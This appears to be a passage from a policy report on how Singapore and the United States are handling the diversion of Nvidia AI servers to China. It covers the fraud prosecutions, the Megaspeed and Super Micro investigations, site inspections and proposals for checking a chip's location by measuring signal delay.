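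Nine days before the first charges, Tan See Leng told Parliament that Singapore has no duty to enforce unilateral controls, and the choice of charge reflects that policy. Shanmugam was blunter in April 2026, when a member of Parliament asked about a US indictment over the diversion of AI technology to China. He said the United States had not approached Singapore with information about Singapore entities in that case, and that Singapore "will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026).

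Singapore has good reason to be careful about enforcing American export controls. It trades heavily with both the United States and China, and if it enforced American controls routinely, it would find it harder to refuse when China asked for the same treatment. Multilateral control lists avoid this problem because they do not belong to any one country. A fraud charge also avoids it, because lying to Dell to obtain its products could be a crime whatever the products were.

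Officials expect companies in Singapore to take other countries' controls into account. Singapore Customs repeated this in an April 2025 circular on advanced semiconductors and AI technology, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025). A company that ignores this expectation may damage its reputation, but it does not commit an offence by doing so.

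The policy may now be changing. In November 2026 the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). This could be little more than a faster way to exchange customs and company records, which would fit the existing policy. It would be a major change if Singapore officials began stopping shipments because they lacked a US licence.

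### When nobody tells a lie

Fraud law catches a diverter who lies to a supplier. But if a Singapore trader tells Dell that it will resell Dell servers to a named Malaysian company, and Dell goes ahead with the sale, the trader has not deceived Dell. Until the US licence rule of November 2026, Dell might not have needed a licence for the sale either, provided that neither buyer had a Chinese parent. If the Malaysian company then sends the servers to China, the trader has still told Dell the truth, unless it knew of the plan and misled Dell about who would use them.

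A trader who openly named a Chinese end user would normally lose the sale, because Dell would need a US licence. Diverters therefore have a reason to lie, and Singapore can prosecute the lie as fraud. Suppliers ask about end users largely because US law makes it risky not to. Singapore can thus punish some evasion of US controls without enforcing the controls themselves, but only where US law has already made the supplier ask who the end user is.

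A dishonest supplier makes fraud harder to prosecute. If a sales manager knows that the named end user is a front and helps to fill in the forms, the buyer can argue that the supplier was not deceived. Prosecutors might answer that the manager's employer was still deceived, but they would need to show who knew what inside a foreign company. They could charge a manager who worked in Singapore, but they would need help from abroad to reach one in California or Taiwan. Supplier complicity is a real possibility, since US prosecutors have brought a criminal case against a co-founder of Super Micro.

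A fraud case can depend heavily on the supplier, but even an honest supplier may be a reluctant witness. To show that it was deceived, it has to open its sales files, which may reveal warning signs that its staff ignored and that US officials could hold against it. In the Megaspeed investigation, the Ministry of Home Affairs complained of "limited cooperation" from Super Micro. Singapore's police and prosecutors asked the US authorities for help with the company in July 2025 and have repeated the request several times since September 2025. By the ministry's account, which is only one side of the story, they had received little information by November 2026.

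If no supplier asks who will use the server, there may be no lie. This could happen when a trader buys second-hand machines or uses a small distributor that does not require end-user forms. Singapore's fraud provisions also cover dishonestly withholding information that one has a legal duty to disclose, but an ordinary buyer rarely has a duty to tell the seller about its customers. The money-laundering charges would also be unavailable, because the servers would not be proceeds of fraud. If the trader also truthfully declared to customs that an unlisted server was going to China, it would apparently break no Singapore law.

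Singapore could close most of these gaps by putting AI chips and servers on its own control list. More modestly, it could require exporters of such servers to tell customs who the end user is. A false answer would then be an offence against Singapore's own authorities, regardless of what the supplier knew or asked. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that "the issue is not with the law" but with enforcement, though he did not rule out changing the law once more facts were known. The case of the honest trader suggests that the law is part of the problem, at least if the aim is to stop diversion and not only dishonesty.

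### Speed, tips and deterrence

The police moved fast at the start. They opened the investigation in February 2025 and raided 22 locations before the end of the month, and the first three men were charged a day after the raids. Foreign pressure may explain some of this speed, since US lawmakers had named Singapore as a diversion risk on 29 January. Shanmugam denied any connection and said that the United States had made no request about the case. Pressure could have had an effect even without a request, because a government under scrutiny has more reason to take an anonymous tip seriously.

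The later stages have been much slower. Prosecutors took 16 months to bring the first charges against companies and more than 20 to charge the first of the later buyers. Complex fraud cases often take this long, and prosecutors needed records from several countries. But Nvidia releases a new generation of chips roughly every one to two years, so the servers may be well on their way to being obsolete by the time a court reaches a verdict. A conviction would punish the people who moved the servers without recovering any of the computing power the servers provided in the meantime.

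Reliance on a tip is a more serious weakness. The alleged false statements to suppliers began in November 2023, about 15 months before the raids, and covered deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars. As far as the public record shows, neither the suppliers' checks nor Singapore's customs controls led to an investigation during that time, and it took a single informant to prompt one. Without the tip, the purchases might have continued, and nobody knows how many similar schemes have had no informant.

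The government says that it cannot see what happens beyond its borders and that every country along the chain has to enforce its own laws. This is a fair response about the servers' movements after Malaysia. It is less convincing about what happened in Singapore, since the alleged buyers, the later buyers and their bank accounts were all there. Customs officers could have compared large server imports with the size and age of the companies ordering them, although such checks would also have flagged many legitimate traders.

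The prosecutions are probably a strong deterrent to people who live and do business in Singapore. A possible 20-year sentence and the loss of a S$55 million house are serious risks, and the charges against later buyers make it harder to find a safe role in the trade. But the rewards can also be large. Prosecutors told the court in 2025 that Wei was believed to have received an eight-figure dividend and Woon a seven-figure bonus from a company involved in the case. Traders will also consider the chance of being caught, which is hard to judge from a single case that began with a tip.

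People who run a Singapore company from abroad have less to fear. The police can freeze its bank accounts and prosecutors can charge the company itself, but the people running it can abandon it if it has only a rented office and no assets. The police are still investigating six people besides Megaspeed's former chief executive, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

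## The Megaspeed investigations in Singapore and the United States

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that reportedly bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia. Authorities in Singapore and the United States are investigating whether some of that hardware went on to China or another undeclared destination. By late November 2026, neither government had announced criminal charges against the company. Singapore's police say they needed records from an American server maker and got little help obtaining them.

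### The company and the allegations

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors. Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner. A new Singapore company, Swiftdata, took over that November. Bloomberg, cited by Liang, reported that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

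Company records list Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, as a director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023, but both governments say she was its chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. Officials in a hub can look up a company's directors in minutes, but in June 2025 Megaspeed's records did not list Huang as one. The only director now on record is Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who signs as chairman and chief executive. When reporters from The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm.

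Megaspeed's ownership matters because US rules required its suppliers to obtain licences if its ultimate parent was in China, even if every server stayed in Malaysia. That requirement took effect in November 2023, the month Swiftdata took over and Huang left the board. Neither government connected these events in its public statement, and the reorganisation may have been unrelated to the rule.

If the parent was in Singapore, the main question is where the servers went, because sending them to China without a licence would have broken US law. Renting computing time on servers outside China to Chinese customers was generally legal under US law until limits on remote access took effect in November 2026. Chinese companies' use of servers in a Malaysian data centre before then would therefore be little evidence of a violation.

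US officials have said less in public than the press coverage suggests. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) says the US authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. In their joint statement, however, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) referred only to "potential export control violations" and to any criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

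Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and has cooperated with BIS inspections. On 12 November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would count its Nvidia processors and check its compliance, as Cheong reports. A full count could explain the reported gap of about 50,000 chips between what Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia catalogued at its sites. But the law firm works for Megaspeed, so its count would be more convincing if investigators could compare it with serial numbers from the server makers.

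Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the US statement. The two departments did not say whether server makers and distributors, which also sell Nvidia chips, stopped supplying Megaspeed at the same time.

### Two accounts of the same case

The US inquiry became public in October 2025. The case drew far more attention a year later, after press reports that US officials suspected Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs then published its account on 12 November 2026, and the two US departments published theirs on 16 November.

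| Date | US account | Singapore account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs open their own inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents inspect the company with Singapore officers and interview Huang | 24 June: BIS carries out a voluntary check, and Singapore first learns of US interest in Megaspeed; police interview Huang and impound her passport |
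| After the June check | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation | |
| 7 July 2025 | | Police and prosecutors ask US authorities for help with Super Micro |
| From September 2025 | | Police repeat the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI |
| February 2026 | | Police find insufficient evidence against Huang; she leaves Singapore |

The dates in the two accounts are consistent, but the accounts differ mainly on how closely the two governments seem to have been working together. The US departments wrote that their agents acted "in conjunction with" Singapore's officers in June 2025, whereas the Singapore ministry said its officials had not known of the American inquiry until that day. Both statements can be true, but if the ministry is right, US officials had been investigating a Singapore company for roughly six to eighteen months without telling the government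 best placed to obtain its bank and customs records.

US officials had less reason to be surprised by the inquiry, since Singapore's home affairs minister had said in March 2025 that he had asked them for information about servers sent to Malaysia, though they may not have known that the inquiry included Megaspeed.

The two US departments did not mention Singapore's requests for help. When The Straits Times asked about the requests, the State Department said it had nothing to add and the FBI did not reply (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). The Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of the arrest of a Super Micro co-founder and declined to say more. Only the Singapore side has claimed that the United States gave little help, but the US side has not denied it.

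### Why Singapore needed foreign records

The Ministry of Home Affairs says that the companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them into the Singapore market. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then left Malaysia, contrary to declarations made in Singapore.

Suppose a company declares that 100 servers are passing through Singapore on their way to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Singapore Customs has the declaration, and the freight forwarder has the shipping papers. To test whether the declaration was false, police first need the supplier's records, which would give the serial numbers of the machines to look for and show what the buyer had told the supplier about their use. Police then need evidence from Malaysia, such as customs records or an inventory of the data centre, to tell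 whether those machines arrived and whether they later left.

Even if prosecutors proved that the servers reached China, they would still have to show, as in the Aperia case, what the people responsible knew and intended at the time. The supplier's correspondence could also help show this, for example if the buyer had asked for delivery to a warehouse or had given the supplier and customs different destinations.

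The Aperia prosecutions are easier to build than a case against Megaspeed because they can rely on alleged sales between companies in Singapore. Megaspeed had its own subsidiaries in Malaysia. A shipment to one of them could be part of an honest plan to run a data centre or a plan to send the servers on to China, and the paperwork in Singapore could look the same in both cases.

Super Micro has an office in Singapore, as Garekar notes, so it is unclear why the police needed American help. Singapore's police can order a company there to produce documents, but an order to a local office may not cover records that the parent company keeps in California. The ministry has not said whether police tried to compel the local office or relied on voluntary cooperation. It has also not said how Malaysia or other destinations responded to its requests, so it is not publicly known whether the American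 records were the only ones missing.

The Justice Department may have had good reasons to hold back. Super Micro employees were potential witnesses or suspects in its own investigation, and prosecutors rarely want another government's police to question them first. US law also keeps grand jury evidence secret, although a court can release it to a foreign prosecutor if the US government asks. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, declined to speculate about the department's motives but said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for giving or withholding information, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

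These reasons explain a delay better than they explain 16 months with little help. US officials could have shared sales records and serial numbers without handing over witness interviews. They could also have told Singapore which records they would provide after the US case ended, which would have helped Singapore's police decide how long to keep a suspect in the country.

### The decision to let Huang leave

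Huang was not based in Singapore, so police used her visit for the June 2025 check to interview her and take her passport. In February 2026, after consulting prosecutors, they concluded there was insufficient evidence that she had committed offences relating to the possibly inaccurate declarations. They returned the passport on 26 February, and she left the same day.

Police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which in Singapore is an alternative to prosecution and not a conviction. The authorities also barred her from returning. The ministry said it had dealt with other cases similarly. In November 2026 the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said there had been "no basis for further prosecution".

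The outcome is open to criticism. Knowingly giving false information to police can be an offence in Singapore, and a charge would have given the authorities a reason to keep Huang there while they waited for foreign records. But it would have meant using a minor charge to hold her over a more serious matter they could not prove. Police could not keep her passport indefinitely, and by February they had been asking the United States for help for more than seven months.

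Police are still investigating Megaspeed and the six people abroad. If they now receive the missing records, they will be able to use them against the company and any assets it has in Singapore. Singapore would probably need another government to arrest and extradite any of the six before it could put them on trial.

### The US trade restrictions and the questions from Congress

On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Three of the seven are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. They include Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex is a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and it had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).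 A loan from a Chinese-owned company would not by itself make the borrower a Chinese company under the US headquarters rule, but it would be a reason to ask who was going to use the servers.

BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that diversion had taken place. A committee of officials from several departments makes these decisions, and it does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof or seek public comment first. The United States could therefore act against Megaspeed with much less evidence than Singapore's prosecutors would need.

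The listing probably reduced Megaspeed's supply of AI chips only modestly. Nvidia had reportedly stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier, and a new US rule had required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand since 19 November. The listing goes further than the rule because it covers every item under US jurisdiction, including ordinary processors, network equipment, software and spare parts, and because BIS will refuse licences by default. This could make existing data centres harder to maintain, but it does not recover any servers that have already gone missing.

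Members of Congress want to know why BIS did not act sooner. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), two senior Democrats cited press reports that Commerce had suspended its investigation after Nvidia contacted officials. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), also in a letter, cited press reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had kept Megaspeed off the Entity List, and they asked whether his family's financial interest in Nvidia had played a part. According to the joint statement, however, the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 check and Commerce did "excellent work".

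A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia had contacted the department's investigators in August 2025 and asked to meet one of them, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told the investigators that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had said it could communicate with them. Nvidia said it consults officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance. BIS said it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". A supplier has legitimate reasons to talk to investigators about a customer, so the contact alone does not show that Nvidia influenced the case.

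The Republican chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce also requested briefings by 2 December, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*. On that day the senior Democrat on the House science committee asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate conflicts of interest involving Nvidia, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026). None of these letters, as published, includes a question about why Singapore's police did not get the records they had requested. Congress may therefore learn whether Commerce was too slow to restrict Megaspeed, but not why the evidence did not reach Singapore's police.

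### The proposed enforcement mechanism

Singapore and the United States are discussing how to work together on chip controls. On 17 November 2026, Wong said that Singapore could help US officials check how companies there were using advanced chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). A week later, he said that the two governments were working on information sharing and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). When reporters asked whether the United States had helped enough with the Megaspeed investigation, he replied that not all the information Singapore had requested was "forthcoming".

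Neither government had published the mechanism's terms by early December. Wong's description suggests that Singapore would give American officials access and information but leave enforcement to them, which would extend what it did in June 2025. US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said on 1 December that he was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on the new export rules, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026).

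Better access for American inspectors in Singapore would not have solved the Megaspeed case. Police believe the servers only passed through on their way to Malaysia, so an inspector at Megaspeed's Singapore premises could examine documents and question managers but would probably find few of the machines. Wong said on 17 November that his government was more concerned about chips used in Singapore than about those in transit. A mechanism built around local data centres would not cover the type of trade police are investigating at Megaspeed.

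How useful the mechanism is would depend on its terms. The June 2025 check was voluntary, and neither government has said what would happen if a company refused one. Both governments would also have to share information. If the United States receives Singapore's customs and company records but Singapore still cannot get an American supplier's sales records, Singapore's police will face the same problem in the next case. A deadline for replies would help too, particularly when a suspect is in the country only briefly.

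### Where the failure lay

Singapore was slow to notice Megaspeed. By the time police opened their inquiry in February 2025, the company had operated under its new name for almost two years. It was buying billions of dollars' worth of hardware, but its directors and registered addresses gave little idea of who was running it. Customs officials had declarations for the servers passing through but apparently did not check whether the servers reached the data centres named as their destination. After 21 months, Singapore has not charged the company. But its police began investigating before they knew that the United States was interested, questioned the chief executive at the first opportunity and asked for the right records within two weeks.

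The United States had more information and more options than Singapore. It had suspicions in 2024, legal authority over Nvidia and Super Micro, and a trade restriction that it could impose without proving a crime but did not use until November 2026. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about American interest since at least the June 2025 check. On the public record, the United States therefore bears more of the responsibility than Singapore. That judgement could change if the Justice Department shows that it did share evidence, or that sharing it would have damaged a case it is about to bring.

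Singapore and the United States already have some duties to share evidence, though a stronger one might have made a difference. Both belong to the UN convention against transnational organised crime, which requires members to help one another with serious cases that involve an organised criminal group. A member can postpone help that would interfere with its own investigation, and this exception could easily cover the Megaspeed requests. The Singapore ministry described a meeting and repeated requests but did not say whether prosecutors had made a formal application under any treaty. If they had not, the United States may have had no legal obligation to answer the requests.

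A duty between these two governments would also cover only part of the route. If servers did go to China, Chinese authorities would have little reason to help prove that someone had evaded controls they oppose. Malaysia could partly make up for this by checking the machines in Megaspeed's data centres against Super Micro's serial numbers. That would show which servers were missing, without the need for records from China.

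## The Super Micro case and checks on servers after delivery

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to send AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Super Micro is the American server maker whose records Singapore's police had been requesting since July 2025. According to the indictment, the men also tried to deceive inspectors who came to check that the Southeast Asian company still had the servers. One of the three has pleaded guilty.

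Such visits are the main way for officials to check on a server after delivery. The US government makes few of them, and their findings soon go out of date. Congress is considering whether to require additional checks, including a test that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal.

### The charges and the pleas

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a board member and senior vice president of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. According to the US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers in that company's name. Prosecutors call it Company-1 and have not said which country it is in.

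Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly sent them on to China. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the sales.

According to the department's announcement, everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 was worth $2.5 billion. Press reports often give this as the value of the servers the men diverted, but the only amount in the announcement for servers that reached China is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors have not published a total, which may be much higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* nevertheless calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case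 ever.

Prosecutors charged each man with conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Sun did so at the same hearing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*.

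Sun changed his plea on 8 October 2026. He pleaded guilty to four counts, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice that was not among the charges announced in March, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court.

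Liaw's trial was due to start in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027. His lawyer had argued that a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro might produce documents that would help his defence (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that no servers were diverted, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did, which a jury will have to decide.

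### What the supplier's own checks found

Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has called the company a victim. In August 2026 it said that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The company also dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules.

In a 2024 internal investigation, a Super Micro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was already running at the time. In August 2025 Super Micro audited the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers. According to the indictment, the servers were already in China and the defendants deceived the auditors.

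A supplier can send auditors without a foreign government's permission if its sales contract gives it the right to inspect the servers. But the people with the most to hide may work for the supplier. Liaw was on Super Micro's board while its compliance staff were checking sales that he had allegedly arranged.

Authorities including the federal grand jury, the US securities regulator, BIS and some foreign authorities have since asked for Super Micro's records, according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026). In a separate case in August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China (SecurityWeek, *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China*, 2026).

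### Who may inspect a server abroad

BIS calls a visit to a foreign buyer or user an end-use check. Officials can make one before they decide on a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, when it is called a post-shipment verification. BIS posts export control officers to American embassies and consulates to make these checks. Its enforcement chief said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024) that it also sends agents from the United States to make checks because it has too few officers abroad.

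These officers have no police powers in the host country, because international law bars a state's officials from exercising official powers in another state without its consent. Some governments let BIS arrange visits directly with companies, while China insists that its commerce ministry arrange them. Singapore's officers took part in the voluntary check at Megaspeed in June 2025.

Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can still put the company on its Unverified List, which makes the company harder to supply. After another 60 days, BIS can move it to the Entity List. The threat of being listed works on a company that wants to keep buying American technology, but it has little effect on a front company that already has its servers and can close the next day.

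### How many checks BIS can make

BIS export control officers made more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to the text of a House bill on congress.wiki. The checks covered every kind of good that BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and only some were post-shipment verifications. BIS processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, or about 32 for each check.

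In September 2024, BIS had about 11 officers abroad. One, based in Singapore, covered Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the worldwide number has since risen to 25 and that BIS has asked Congress to fund a total of more than 65. These figures do not show how many officers now work in Southeast Asia.

The extra officers are part of a much larger BIS request for fiscal 2027, for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2024.

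If 65 officers worked at the 2024 rate of roughly 130 checks each, they could make about 8,000 a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the 2024 total may include checks by visiting agents, but even a lower number would be a large increase. AI chips are also easier to cover than most controlled goods because big data centres are few and hard to hide. A few dozen visits a year could cover most of the large sites in Singapore and Malaysia.

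Officers also need to know where the servers are. Until November 2026 a seller could usually send AI servers to a Singapore-owned company without a licence, so BIS could not learn of the sale from a licence application. American export declarations cover shipments that leave the United States, but not servers sent directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia. For those, BIS depends on the supplier's records or on help from the importing country's customs service.

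### What a visit can establish

An inspector can find out whether the declared site exists, how many servers are there and whether their serial numbers match the supplier's list. Running servers are better evidence than servers in storage, because the inspector can read the chips' identifiers electronically. An inspector would need the rental contracts to learn who is using the servers remotely, but may have no right to see those contracts.

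Servers that stay in storage are a warning sign. They lose value as newer chips come out, so a genuine cloud company wants them installed and rented out. A delay can have an innocent cause, such as a building that has no power connection yet, but an inspector can ask to see the building and the power contract.

An inspector can detect missing servers by checking a random sample instead of counting every machine. Suppose a company has 5,000 servers on its books and 10 per cent are missing. If the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines, the chance that all 30 are present is about 0.9^30, or 4 per cent, so the inspector has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the inspector chooses the numbers and the company cannot substitute other machines.

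Inspections also work better when they are unannounced. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared for a Commerce Department inspection, so they must have known it was coming. Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit, and prosecutors have not said whether the officer believed him. A visit that requires the consent of the company and the host government is hard to make without warning, unless both have agreed in advance to short-notice inspections.

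Even an accurate inspection result can go out of date quickly. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly left for China within about three weeks. If an inspector had found them all in place in mid-April 2025, BIS could no longer have relied on that finding by mid-May. The Commerce inspection took place around December 2025, about seven months after those shipments. If inspectors visit a site once a year, its owner can have most of a year to move the servers.

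### Locating a chip by signal delay

Officials can check a chip's location far more often over a network than in person. A test server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km. A chip that answers within 5 ms must be within 500 km of the test server. The table gives the shortest possible round trip from a test server in Singapore, using straight-line distances.

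| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | about 20 km | 0.2 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | about 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | about 900 km | 9 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | about 1,430 km | 14 ms |
| Sanya, on China's Hainan island | about 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | about 2,600 km | 26 ms |

A 5 ms reply therefore rules out Shenzhen and every other large Chinese city. The test cannot distinguish Singapore from Johor, because their reply times differ by only 0.2 ms, which is less than the ordinary variation in network equipment. US law treats a move from Singapore to Johor as a re-export that may need its own licence, and the test would miss it. But it could have helped Singapore's police in the Megaspeed investigation, because a fast reply would have shown that a server had not gone to China.

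A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. Indirect cable routes and busy equipment delay signals, so a chip in Singapore might take 30 ms to reply. The tester can repeat the test many times and keep the shortest delay. If a chip never replies quickly, or stops replying, it might be in China, but it might also be switched off or have a bad connection, so someone has to check in person.

The calculation depends on how fast signals travel and how long the chip takes to sign the number. Radio signals can travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre. That would extend the 5 ms limit to about 750 km, but a round trip to Shenzhen would still take at least 17 ms. If signing takes 10 ms and the tester makes no allowance for it, no reply can show that the chip is within 1,000 km. If the tester subtracts the 10 ms, it has to be sure that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

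The most important assumption is that nobody can copy the secret key. With a copy, a computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in China. The test is therefore only as reliable as the chip's protection against tampering, and older chips that get the function through a software update may be less secure than chips designed for it.

The test is also more useful in hubs farther from large Chinese cities. Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates are far enough away to allow a generous time limit for the reply. Taipei is only about 250 km from Fuzhou on the Chinese mainland, so a test server there would need a reply in less than 2.5 ms to rule Fuzhou out.

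### The main objections

A common worry about building location checks into chips is that any new channel into a data centre could give attackers a way in. Customers also fear that a chip that can report its location could be made to shut down on command. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions, which Nvidia said its chips did not have. A delay test only requires the chip to sign a number and does not need any power to control it. Independent experts could examine the code to confirm this, but they could not guarantee that it was free of mistakes. Some government data centres have no outside connection and would need a test server on site or a visit.

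Whoever runs the test also learns roughly where the customer's chips are and when they are online, though not what they are computing. Locating chips to within 500 km reveals little about a company whose address is already on the export papers. Foreign governments may still object to an American company or agency collecting this information about data centres on their territory. A hub could run the test servers itself and report only the chips that fail.

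The test servers should cost little, because a few could cover a whole region. Chipmakers would have to pay to design and secure the function, and officials would have to investigate slow replies, most of which would probably have innocent causes. Someone would also have to keep a registry of which chip belongs at which site.

Chip sellers fear that foreign customers will buy from someone else if American chips come with tracking. But three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in a letter that more reliable checks would raise sales and speed up export approvals, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). The companies acknowledged that they would benefit from the law. The sellers have an interest too, and neither side has much evidence, because no government has yet required such checks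 on a large scale. A buyer who would otherwise wait months for a licence might well accept a location check to get a faster decision.

### US legislation and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced chips against diversion. In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress nearly always passes the defence bill, and the final text was due in December.

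The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (quoted at length in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover servers already abroad unless their owners moved or resold them.

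The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and the options include location signals, site inspections and company statements. Signals would be the most demanding. A company statement could be little more than another end-user form, and false statements about end users are central to both the Aperia and Super Micro cases. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, criticises the bill for specifying only "periodic" inspections and not random ones, and the Super Micro allegations support that criticism.

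The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reported that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

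Nvidia's software suggests that at least a basic location check is feasible. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, partly by measuring the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, as part of an optional tool that customers could install to monitor their equipment. An honest data-centre company could use it to reassure suppliers and officials, but a company that planned to send its servers to China would not install it unless the law or its sales contract required it to.

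## Malaysia's permit for AI chips in transit

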